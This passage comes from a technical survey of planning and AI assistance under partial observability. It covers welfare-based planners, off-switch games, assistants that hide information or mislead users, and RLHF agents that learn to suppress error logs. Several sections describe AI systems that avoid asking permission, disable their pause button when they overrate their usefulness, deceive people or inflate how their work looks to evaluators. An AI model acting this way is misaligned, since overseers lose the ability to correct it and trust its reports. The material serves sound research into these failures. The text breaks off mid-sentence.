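Meeting the theorem's requirements is still infeasible. Suppose the model is perfect, there are only two actions, γ is 0.5, the tolerance is 10% of the range, and the planner may fail 5% of the time. The theorem then requires a depth of eight steps and about 2.5 million samples for each action at every branch, or more than 10⁵⁰ imagined states. In a country of ten million, a planner that used the arithmetic mean would have to ask roughly a third of the population to judge them. A real planner might do well with far fewer samples, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

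Other welfare functions require larger polls. If utilities range from 0.01 to 1, a planner using the geometric mean would have to poll more than 90% of the same population. The minimum is even harder to estimate, because it may depend on one person. A random poll of 1,000 people in a population of a million will miss the worst-off person 99.9% of the time. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore leave the minimum out of their main theorems.

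Berdoz and Wattenhofer also assume that people's preferences never change and that people can observe and judge whole social states. In the water-supply example, villagers who didn't know their water was unsafe would report being satisfied with it, and a planner with a perfect model of the village would keep supplying it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest extending the analysis to POMDPs in future work.

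People's judgements are even less reliable if the planner controls what they know. *Steering the Herd* (2025) models a planner that influences how precise people's information is while they learn from one another. A planner that cared about people's welfare always raised it, but planners with their own aims cut welfare by 40 to 50%, mainly by making the information less precise.

### Using the planner as a filter

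Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that their planner could be the main tool for social decisions. They propose using it to filter the decisions of another system whose reasoning nobody can check, such as one built on a language model.

An action counts as safe if the best policy available afterwards would have an expected value of at least ω, a floor set by the designers. The filter estimates each action's value Q̂ with the planning algorithm and allows the action only if

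Q̂(s, a) ≥ γω + U_max + α

The margin α covers possible errors from the model, the polls and the limited number of samples. The other system then chooses among the remaining actions, or stops if there are none.

The filter works with any model in principle, but a worse model requires a larger margin. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no action can be worth more than 10. A model that estimates a 50% chance as 55% adds about 10 to the margin, so the filter blocks every action, however low the floor. The model therefore has to be more accurate than that, which is a much looser requirement than the one for near-optimal planning but still demanding for a model of society.

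The filter's guarantee is also weaker than the word "safe" suggests, because the floor applies to the average over possible next states. An action with equal chances of leading to a state worth 10 and a state worth 0 counts as safe for a floor of 5. If the system stops, the society carries on without decisions, which may itself cause harm.

### Which errors change the decision

The accuracy condition treats all errors of the same size alike, but the welfare function determines which errors lead to a bad decision. Suppose option A gives two people utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while option B gives them 0.4 each. The planner may misread the second person's utility under A. The table shows which option the planner picks, with the computed welfare of A and then B in brackets.

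| Reading of the 0.1 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | A (0.5, 0.4) | B (0.3, 0.4) | B (0.1, 0.4) |
| 0.3 | A (0.6, 0.4) | A (0.52, 0.4) | B (0.3, 0.4) |
| 0.5 | A (0.7, 0.4) | A (0.67, 0.4) | A (0.5, 0.4) |

A planner that maximises the geometric mean switches to the wrong option once the reading exceeds 0.18, and one that maximises the minimum switches once it exceeds 0.4. Under the arithmetic mean, no error about this person can change the choice, because the first person's 0.9 keeps A ahead.

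Errors about the first person have the opposite effect. If the planner reads the 0.9 as 0.6, the arithmetic mean wrongly switches to B, while the other two rules still correctly choose B. An egalitarian planner can therefore know little about people who are doing well, but it needs accurate information about those who are doing badly, who may be the hardest to reach.

The first person also has a reason to lie. By reporting 0.05 instead of 0.4 for option B, they can make A score higher than B on both the geometric mean and the minimum.

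Errors about people with almost nothing affect the geometric mean most. If one person has a utility of 1 and another has 0, the geometric mean is 0. Misreading the 0 as 0.01 raises it to 0.1, ten times the error, while the arithmetic mean rises by only 0.005 and the minimum by 0.01. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows that, for any p with 0 ≤ p < 1, a p-mean can magnify a small error without limit.

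Cousins also gives an example of how much data this can require. Everyone in the first group has a utility of 1, while people in the second have either 1 or 0. If the two groups have equal weight, it can take about 300 observations to estimate the geometric mean to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the second group has a weight of only 10%, it can take 30 billion. This is because welfare is then 0 if nobody in the second group has a utility of 1, but 0.1 if one person in ten billion does.

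A designer can avoid the problem by adding a constant to everyone's utility to keep all utilities well above zero, but this changes the objective. In the example above, the geometric mean ranks A above B only if the constant is greater than 0.35. The constant doesn't affect how the minimum ranks options, but as it grows, every other p-mean comes to rank them as the arithmetic mean does. A designer who chose the geometric mean to give extra weight to the worst-off therefore gradually loses that extra weight.

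### Does a fairer objective need more data?

Even so, some results suggest that fairer objectives are no harder to learn. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study an agent that has to choose one policy for M groups of people. It doesn't know their utilities and learns them from n recorded comparisons per group, each showing which of two options the group preferred. For the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum alike, the shortfall from the best achievable welfare is at most proportional to

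C √( [ r² + (d r² log d)/M + log(M/η) ] / n )

Here d is the number of features that describe an option, r is the number of underlying dimensions on which the groups' tastes differ, and η is the accepted chance of failure. C is small if the records cover the kinds of option that the best policy would choose. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound under all three rules.

This doesn't contradict Cousins. Zhong and colleagues add a constant that keeps every utility above zero, and they note that changing the constant could change which policy is best. The shared rate also leaves out constant factors, which can be large for the geometric mean when someone has very little utility.

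Recording which group made each comparison matters. Suppose half the population values three options at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent pools all the comparisons, the three options look equally good, and it may pick one that leaves half the people with nothing. If it keeps the groups separate, it picks the middle option whether it maximises the geometric mean or the minimum of the groups' values. In simulations with 24 groups, agents that pooled the comparisons fell well short of the best policy even with 3,000 or more comparisons per group.

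Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compare how much welfare an agent loses under different rules while it learns by acting in an unknown environment. Their upper bound on this loss doesn't depend on the number of people under the minimum rule, but even the unavoidable loss grows exponentially with that number under the Nash rule.

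Much of this difference comes from units, because Mandal and Gan use the product of utilities instead of the geometric mean. With five people and runs of ten steps, the product can reach 100,000, while the minimum can't exceed 10. Dividing each upper bound by the highest welfare possible under its rule leaves the bound for the product larger only by a factor equal to the number of people.

Mandal and Gan also give a reason to prefer the Nash rule despite its drawback. They prove that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, one of which is that welfare must rise whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. The minimum does not meet this condition because it ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off.

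*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to Berdoz and Wattenhofer's question. Its agent learns a model by trying every action many times in each state it can easily reach, and then plans in that model. Cousins and colleagues prove that this gives nearly optimal welfare if the welfare function magnifies errors by at most a fixed factor λ. The bound on the number of exploratory actions grows roughly with λ³, so doubling λ may require eight times as many. The proof covers the arithmetic mean and the minimum but not the geometric mean, for which no such λ exists. Berdoz and Wattenhofer rule out this kind of exploration because a government can't try every policy on its citizens.

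More recent work mostly reduces the computation needed to optimise fair objectives. *Projection Optimization* (2025) trains a separate policy for each objective and then combines them for any p up to 1, with almost no further training. Kim and colleagues compute a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every such p, which helps when people can't agree on a welfare function. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if utilities are linear, a single list of numbers captures everything about a model that affects a weighted sum of people's welfare.

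*Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) gives guarantees for choosing policies under welfare functions other than the mean. It assumes that welfare can be estimated at nearly the same rate as the mean, but Cousins's example shows that this assumption can fail near zero. All four still require knowing how an action will affect people.

### Taking turns

Berdoz and Wattenhofer calculate welfare at each step and add up the results. This can lead a planner with a perfect model to choose a policy that is worse for everybody.

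Suppose one action gives two people utilities of 1 and 0.01, a second gives them 0.01 and 1, and a third gives them 0.2 each. If the planner picked one of the first two at random at each step, each person would get about 0.5 per step on average, for a discounted total of about 5 at γ = 0.9. The third action would give each of them a total of 2. But the geometric mean at each step is 0.1 for the first two actions and 0.2 for the third, so the planner always chooses the third. This would be reasonable if a low utility at one step did harm that a high utility at another couldn't make up for, but otherwise both people would prefer to take turns.

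Cousins and colleagues instead apply the welfare function to each person's expected total, so their agent would take turns. For the arithmetic mean, the minimum and similar rules, they show how to compute the best policy efficiently in a known environment. Fan and colleagues' objective, which takes the geometric mean of the totals in each possible outcome and then averages across outcomes, is much harder to maximise. They prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best value, even in small, known environments, unless P = NP.

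A planner whose objective is based on people's totals also has to track what each person has received so far, because the same action in the same state can be right or wrong depending on those amounts. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add each person's running total to the state and use it to steer an agent towards a fairer policy without retraining it.

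Without such a record, the planner faces state aliasing. In an example from Cousins and colleagues, each action gives a reward of 1 to one of two people, and one of them may have received a reward before the choices begin. If that earlier reward is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a planner with this information rewards the other person 56% of the time, and both end up with 5. A planner without this information splits its choices evenly, and they end up with 5.5 and 4.5.

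## Assistants that serve people whose knowledge and goals they cannot see

An assistant may serve only one person, rather than the millions a social planner serves, but it still can't directly observe what that person wants or knows, so both are part of the hidden state. The person usually can't see everything the assistant has found out, either.

### One objective, two sets of observations

An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human does. Since the assistant can't gain at the human's expense, any problems between them must come from differences in knowledge or from mistakes.

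Early analyses of assistance games assumed that both players, the human and the assistant, see the full state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and gives each player separate observations. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected reward. Finding one is intractable in general, so most of what researchers know comes from theorems and very small examples.

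A shared objective often gives the assistant a reason to be open. In one example, the assistant installs a piece of software on a remote machine where logging is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on and shows her its failures. (Training on people's ratings can instead teach an assistant to hide them.)

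### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to study whether an assistant would let a human turn it off. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or ask the human, who then approves the action or switches the assistant off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +3 or −5, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking is worth 1.5 on average, because the human approves the action only if it is worth +3. A rational human who knows everything the assistant knows can always decide at least as well as the assistant, so the assistant never loses by asking.

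Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the assistant know things that the human doesn't. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files, and the assistant writes code to do it. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The code is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

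| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. The human doesn't know what kind of code she is approving. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses and gets 0. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she approves. Each version is equally likely, so always asking is worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

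The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. With modern code, the human refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The policy is therefore worth 1.75 on average, the most the two can achieve. If both could see everything, they would get 2, so they lose 0.25 from missing information. Requiring the assistant always to ask would lower their average by another 0.75.

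The human in this game makes the same choices whether or not she takes into account that the assistant asks only about modern code. Either way, the assistant's best response is to run legacy code without asking first.

One might expect the assistant to ask more often if the human knew more. Garber and colleagues show that it can ask less. In a variant with three equally likely versions, the two types of code have these payoffs:

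| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for a value of 1. If she sees the full version number, the best policy is worth 4/3, and under it the assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The full number lets her distinguish the one case where type B is disastrous from the one where it is useful, but only if she knows that the code is type B. She knows this whenever the assistant asks, because it never asks about type A.

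Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the human a limited message, can also make it ask less. Unlimited communication in either direction avoids this problem. In the original file game, the assistant could tell the human what kind of code it had written and then always ask, or the human could tell the assistant her version and let it decide alone. Both arrangements achieve the full shared payoff of 2, but the human stays in control only in the first.

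If the human and the assistant are both rational, more information never lowers the best payoff they can achieve. But if the human ignores what the assistant's choice implies, giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant might prefer to keep her less informed.

Even if an assistant avoids the off switch only when this raises the human's own payoff, there can be reasons to object. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about. An error in the assistant's model would be another reason. Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 corrupts the disk, for a payoff of −10, and that the human knows this but the assistant still uses −1. The assistant runs legacy code without asking and expects an average payoff of 1.75, but the true average is (3 − 10 + 0 + 5)/4 = −0.5. If it had always asked, she would have refused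 every time, for a payoff of 0. The assistant therefore underestimates the value of asking whenever the human may know of a danger that its model leaves out.

The game lasts one round, and asking costs nothing. Whether situations like these examples are common in real life is an open question.

### When a helpful assistant hides things

Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with the human's observations if some other action would have the same effects and reward but give her more information. They find three reasons an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the human might still interfere.

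An assistant may hide information from a human because it has no better way to communicate what it knows. Suppose a human asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Only some of them are compatible with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. If all the assistant can do is hide entries, it should hide the incompatible ones. She then picks a version that works, even if she doesn't know that the list is filtered.

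Hiding an entry, taken by itself, removes information. But if the human knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from the filtered list which versions are compatible, which she could not have done from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference when it is judged by the whole policy rather than by a single action. If the assistant can send messages freely, it doesn't need to hide anything. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so some reason to filter remains.

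In a more troubling case, the assistant misleads a person to learn what she wants. She has to choose between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processors. She cares a little about the brand of processor and a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics chips, but the assistant doesn't know her preferences. By making one of the computers look like a graphics machine, the assistant can learn her stronger preference from her choice and use it when scheduling later jobs for her. She makes one decision on false information so that the assistant can make better decisions later. The assistant has no incentive to mislead her in this way if she can tell it what she prefers and it can send messages to her.

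The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary omits the size of the difference. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^(β × value), a common model of imperfect choice in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes grow.

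At β = 1, a reader of the summary chooses between a setting worth 4 on average and one worth 0, picks the better one 98.2% of the time, and gets 3.93 on average. A reader of the manual almost never errs when the better setting is worth 7, but errs 27% of the time when it is worth 1, and gets 3.86 on average. The summary does slightly better only because of the assumption about errors, since a person who never errs gets an average of 4 from either.

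Emmons and colleagues study the trade-off with a game in which a person picks one of several products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number, the assistant sees the second for some or all of the products, and the assistant can only hide products. Hiding a product communicates what the assistant knows but prevents the person from seeing that product's first number. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

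With two products and a person who always picks the best one they can see, the right policy can be worked out by hand. If the assistant hides nothing, the person gets the larger of the two first numbers, which averages 2/3. If it hides a product, the person gets an average of 1/2, which is 1/6 less. Hiding the product with the lower second number raises the average second number by half the difference between the two, because the person would have picked the other product half the time anyway. The assistant should therefore hide that product only if its second number is lower by more than 1/3.

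This rule raises the average value from 1.167 to 1.216, close to the 1.233 that someone who saw everything would get. But if the assistant's readings were pure noise and it trusted them anyway, the same rule would lower the value to 1.093, a larger loss than the gain a good filter could provide.

A person who knows the assistant's policy, or is right on average about what it might be, can allow for the items that interference hides. Interference then makes them less certain but not systematically wrong. The person with the two computers doesn't suspect anything, so they can end up with false beliefs.

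### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant that has to infer a person's goal can get it wrong. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the assistant should instead increase the person's control over their surroundings, whatever their goal is.

Their measure is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues had introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about the state they end up in:

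empowerment(s) = max I(actions; final state | s)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, and I is mutual information, measured in bits. If the environment isn't random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person could reach. Du and colleagues multiply empowerment by a weight and add it to whatever other reward the assistant has.

In one example, a robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. If the robot tries to infer the person's goal, it wrongly concludes that they want door B. If it instead maximises the person's empowerment, it opens both B and C. Opening A or D would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. The robot can therefore help without knowing the person's goal, but it still has to know where the doors lead and how big the person is.

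In a simulated test, heavy blocks trapped a person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. Some assistants used the person's movements to infer the goal from a list of candidates. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, and the average number of steps in successful trials where the person started in the centre.

| Assistant | Success from a corner | Success from the centre | Steps from the centre |
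|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal, two candidates including the true one | 100% | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers goal, two candidates, true one missing | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers goal, every square a candidate | 90% | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises a cheaper approximation | 99% | 100% | 6.71 |

Inferring a person's goal works best when the assistant's list of possible goals is short and includes the true one. With a long list, or one that left out the true goal, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of that goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, so the assistant got no new evidence and never corrected its mistake. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would have moved the block.

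Exact empowerment is too slow to compute in most settings, so Du and colleagues also tried an approximation based on how widely the possible end states vary. An assistant using this approximation occasionally blocked the user's goal too, but it raised real people's success rate in a spacecraft-landing game, mainly by keeping the craft stable.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the approach to coding assistants. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the next step becomes hard to predict, leaving the design decisions to the programmer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that when an assistant empowers its user, it can take options away from a bystander.

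Empowerment also counts control over things that nobody cares about. Suppose one control panel can show any of 1,024 wallpapers, while another can open any one of four doors. The first gives 10 bits of empowerment and the second only 2, even if the person just wants to leave the room. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant's error of this kind can be arbitrarily large. In randomly generated environments, empowerment was correlated with a measure based on attaining goals, but the two agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

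### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025) developed such a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In August 2026, they revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which derives most of the formulas from axioms. The revised version appears below.

A goal g is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal, the assistant asks how likely the person would be to attain it if they were pursuing it:

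C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γₕ E[ C(s′, g) ]

C is zero if the interaction ends before the person reaches the goal. γₕ is the person's discount factor. The expectation depends on the assistant's policy and on its model of how people behave when they want g. The assistant never estimates which goal the person has.

A person's individual power combines all the possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

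Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliability. At ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. A choice between two fair coin tosses that together cover four outcomes gives log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits, although it puts twice as many goals within reach.

The next formula combines people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

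For a fixed population, this ranks outcomes the same way as the p-mean of the previous section with p = −ξ, applied to each person's effective number of goals. At ξ = 1, giving two people 4 options each is better than giving 16 to one and 2 to the other, although the second arrangement has more total bits. The assistant also can't justify taking away someone's last choice between two options by giving more power to another person who already has at least two options.

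Long-term power then combines all future steps and averages over what might happen:

L = −log₂ E[ ( Σₜ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ) )^ρ ]

A larger η makes the assistant favour power that stays steady over time. Ignoring discounting, at η = 1 it prefers 1 bit of power in each of two steps to none in one step and 2 bits in the other. A larger ρ makes the assistant avoid uncertainty more strongly.

The assistant chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power the action leads to, in bits, averaged over the possible next states. It therefore doesn't always take the action with the highest expected power. At β = 5, an advantage of one bit makes one action 32 times as likely as another.

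Heitzig and Potham choose this soft maximisation partly as a guard against model error, since some actions will only seem to empower people. The protection is limited, because if the model overrates an action by 3 bits compared with an equally good one, the assistant is 32,768 times as likely to choose the overrated one. Softness also adds a risk. According to the 2025 paper, if such an assistant has access to a switch that destroys the world, there is some small probability that it will use it.

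### What the assistant still has to get right

With this objective, the assistant doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal, but it does need an accurate model of how the world works and how people pursue their goals. Errors in either part of the model can mislead it, and several of Heitzig and Potham's worked examples are simple enough to show by how much.

Suppose the assistant decides how many options to offer, each attaining a different goal, and the person choosing among them makes the same kind of errors as in the example with the manual. If the assistant offers too many, the person often picks the wrong one. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is now the person's accuracy. Someone with β = 3 errs about 5% of the time when choosing between one right and one wrong option, and someone with β = 5 errs less than 1% of the time. At ζ = 2, the formula gives 19 options for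 the first person and 147 for the second.

An assistant that mistakes the first person for the second will offer 147 options and calculate that the person has 5.2 bits of power. The person has 1.1 bits, because they find the option they want just 12% of the time. They would have had 2.4 bits with 19 options.

A wrong estimate of the person's error rate also affects how often the assistant checks an order before carrying it out. Suppose a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time and γₕ is 0.99. If the assistant obeys at once, the person's ability to attain their goal is 0.891. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.964, but asking a second time lowers it to 0.958 because each question causes a delay. (The 2025 paper recommended asking twice because its formula left out the delay in the first round of questions.) If the assistant estimated the error rate at only 1%, however,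 it would obey at once.

The most serious example concerns the off switch again. The assistant can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. Heitzig and Potham find that it will usually disable the destroy button, because people would lose its help permanently. It leaves the pause button on if, roughly,

pγᵣd < 1

where p is the chance per step that the person pauses it, and d is the number of extra goals the person can attain with its help. With p = 0.05 and γᵣ = 0.99, the limit is about 20. An assistant that raises the person's effective number of goals from 90 to 100 would leave the button on. If it wrongly believed that the person could attain only 70 goals without it, it would disable the button. Overrating its own usefulness is therefore enough to make it refuse to be paused.

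None of this has been tested much. In the only experiment, from the 2025 paper, a robot shared a small grid with a simulated person behind a locked door. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. But the person behaved just as the robot's model predicted, so the runs did not test how the method copes when that model is wrong. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a follow-up.

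Both papers warn that training might produce a convenient but inaccurate world model and so lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. An assistant whose objective is computed by its own model could then score well without helping anyone. The earlier paper suggests that an assistant that is unsure how error-prone people are should average over a range of possibilities, for example error rates between 0.1% and 5%.

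### What the person doesn't know

People can use an option only if they know about it. The 2025 paper considers one part of this problem, that people may not know what the assistant will do. Suppose the assistant does task A or task B when someone presses one of two buttons. If it labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a rational person can get either task and has 1 bit of power. If it leaves them blank, the person has to guess, so they attain either goal half the time and have log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit, which is less than the 0 bits they would have with no choice at all.

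To produce this result, Heitzig and Potham have the assistant assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, but they use it because it gives the assistant a reason to explain itself and make commitments. The model error is deliberate, and its effect here is benign.

People may also not know the state of the world. Suppose a person might want to go to any of four rooms. Two are open, and the other two are behind a door the person believes is locked. The assistant unlocks the door without the person seeing. It can then tell the person, which delays everything by one step, or say nothing.

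In the assistant's model, people see the state of every door. If the assistant says nothing, it counts four attainable goals and computes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it speaks, the delay lowers each C to 0.99 and the total to 1.97 bits. It therefore prefers to say nothing, even though the person never tries a door they believe is locked.

| | Power the assistant computes | Actual power |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door and say nothing | 2 bits | 1 bit |
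| Unlock the door and say so | 1.97 bits | 1.97 bits |

The assistant overrates the silent policy by one bit and chooses it for that reason, which is model exploitation. It models the door perfectly but is wrong about what the person has seen. That error causes the whole loss of 0.97 bits, since the assistant could have spoken without learning anything new.

An appendix to the 2025 paper contains a version for partial observability that could avoid this mistake. In it, each person acts on a memory of what they have observed. The assistant averages 1/X over the memories that person might have, where X is the effective number of goals (at ξ = 1), and a lower average is better. Cases where the person knows little therefore count heavily. If q is the chance that the person noticed the door being unlocked, saying nothing scores q/4 + (1 − q)/2 and speaking scores 1/3.92, so the assistant should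 speak unless it is at least 98% sure that the person noticed. Heitzig and Potham have not tested this version. The 2026 paper takes a model of human behaviour as given, so it would handle the door case correctly only if that model, or its description of the state, included what people have seen.

The assistant may even prefer that people be wrong about each other. In one of the 2025 examples, two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, so an assistant can get both to cooperate by convincing each that the other will defect.

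With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the sum that the assistant is designed to keep low is 3.6 in that case, compared with 10 if one defects and both know it, so the objective clearly favors the deception. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what the assistant believes. The penalty would discourage the lie, but it would be only as good as the assistant's estimate of people's beliefs.

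Data on what people actually achieve could reveal some of these errors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results about a modelled human apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. They also derive a quantity for monitoring how much power users keep. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain it by chance, and both rates can come from logs of past interactions. In the example with the door, the assistant would predict that everyone reaches the room they want, but in the logs, people who want either of the two rooms behind the door would never get there.

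## Rewards learned from people who see only part of what happened

Developers usually train language models on people's judgements of the models' work. If those people see only part of what a model did, their resulting mistakes become part of the objective. An agent trained this way can do the wrong thing even if it sees everything, predicts the world perfectly and plans without a mistake.

### From comparisons to a reward

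In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at pairs of episodes, such as two attempts at a task, and choose the better one. A program fits a reward function to these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise that reward.

The program needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the model of imperfect choice from the previous section, which for two episodes gives

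Pr(episode 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where G is the return, the total reward of an episode, and β is again the person's accuracy. If people see everything and choose this way, the choice probabilities reveal the difference in return between any two episodes. Enough comparisons therefore determine every return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the agent sees the full state but the person sees only observations, such as a log file. The person has a belief B(s′ | o) about which episode s′ produced the observations o, and judges the episode by its expected return under that belief. For an episode s that produces the observations o(s), this is

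G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′)

A standard program assumes that the person saw the whole episode, so it learns G_obs instead of G. The trained agent then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs under its policy, which measures how good its work looks rather than how good it is. The policy's true value is J, the average of G.

A person who sees only part of what happened will still be right on average if they know the agent's exact policy, know how the environment works and update by Bayes' rule. This would be true even of someone who saw nothing. In practice nobody knows the policy that well, and training keeps changing it.

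### Hiding an error message

Suppose an agent has installed the drivers for a graphics chip and can now either stop or try to install CUDA, the software from the previous section's example. The ordinary installation command logs both successes and failures. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation doesn't appear in the log.

In the example from Lang and colleagues, stopping after the drivers has a return of 1, a successful installation has a return of 11, and a logged failure has a return of −4. A hidden failure has a return of −4 − r, where r is how much the person minds the hiding. We assume r = 1 and a success rate of 50%.

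If the log includes the drivers but not CUDA, the person can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Someone who thinks both possibilities are equally likely values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. They value a visible failure at −4, so the agent gains 2 by hiding it.

| Policy | True value (J) | Value the agent maximises (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
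| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent therefore learns to hide errors. The learned objective values this policy at 4.5, more than any policy can really achieve.

The person rewards hiding as long as their suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure, is below 5/(5 + r), or 83% here. The true loss is only 0.5 because r is small. But someone with a suspicion of 10% would reward hiding even at r = 40, where the true loss would be 20.

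More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so that the best policy is to stop after the drivers. A person whose suspicion is 90% values the silent log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the person values it correctly because they can see exactly what happened. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to avoid seeming to hide an error. This is worth 3.5 less than stopping after the drivers. If the person's suspicion were below 83%, the agent would hide errors instead. No level of suspicion leads to the right policy when the success rate is below one third.

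In a second example, the agent can install NumPy, a Python package, with a command that logs only failures. Success is worth 5 and failure −1, and the success rate is again 50%, so the command is worth 2 on average. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the person dislikes reading it, which lowers the reward by 1.

A person who takes silence as success 90% of the time rates a silent log at 4.5. The agent can get this rating by doing nothing, whereas a real attempt might leave a visible failure, so it skips the installation. A person who takes silence as success only 10% of the time gets the long log, though both people would prefer the quiet installation.

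Lang and colleagues also ran RLHF on choices from a simulated person. The trained agent switched policies exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and in the NumPy example it did so in all but four of the settings they tried.

### Why one of two failures must occur

Lang and colleagues define two errors in the person's estimate. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which the person overrates episodes under a policy, counting only the episodes they overrate. The underestimation error E⁻ does the same for episodes they underrate. They then define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the truly best one:

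- **Deceptive inflation** is a higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs. The agent makes its results look better than they are.
- **Overjustification** is a lower E⁻ together with a lower J. The agent pays too much to make a good impression.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, since it raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5. The pointless CUDA installation is overjustification, since it lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work. The advisor learns more about the work, but this is a poor use of the meeting because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

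Their theorem covers cases where each state always produces the same observation. If the trained policy is not truly best, and the best policy does not maximise J_obs, then the trained policy must show at least one of the two failures. The proof is short, because for every policy

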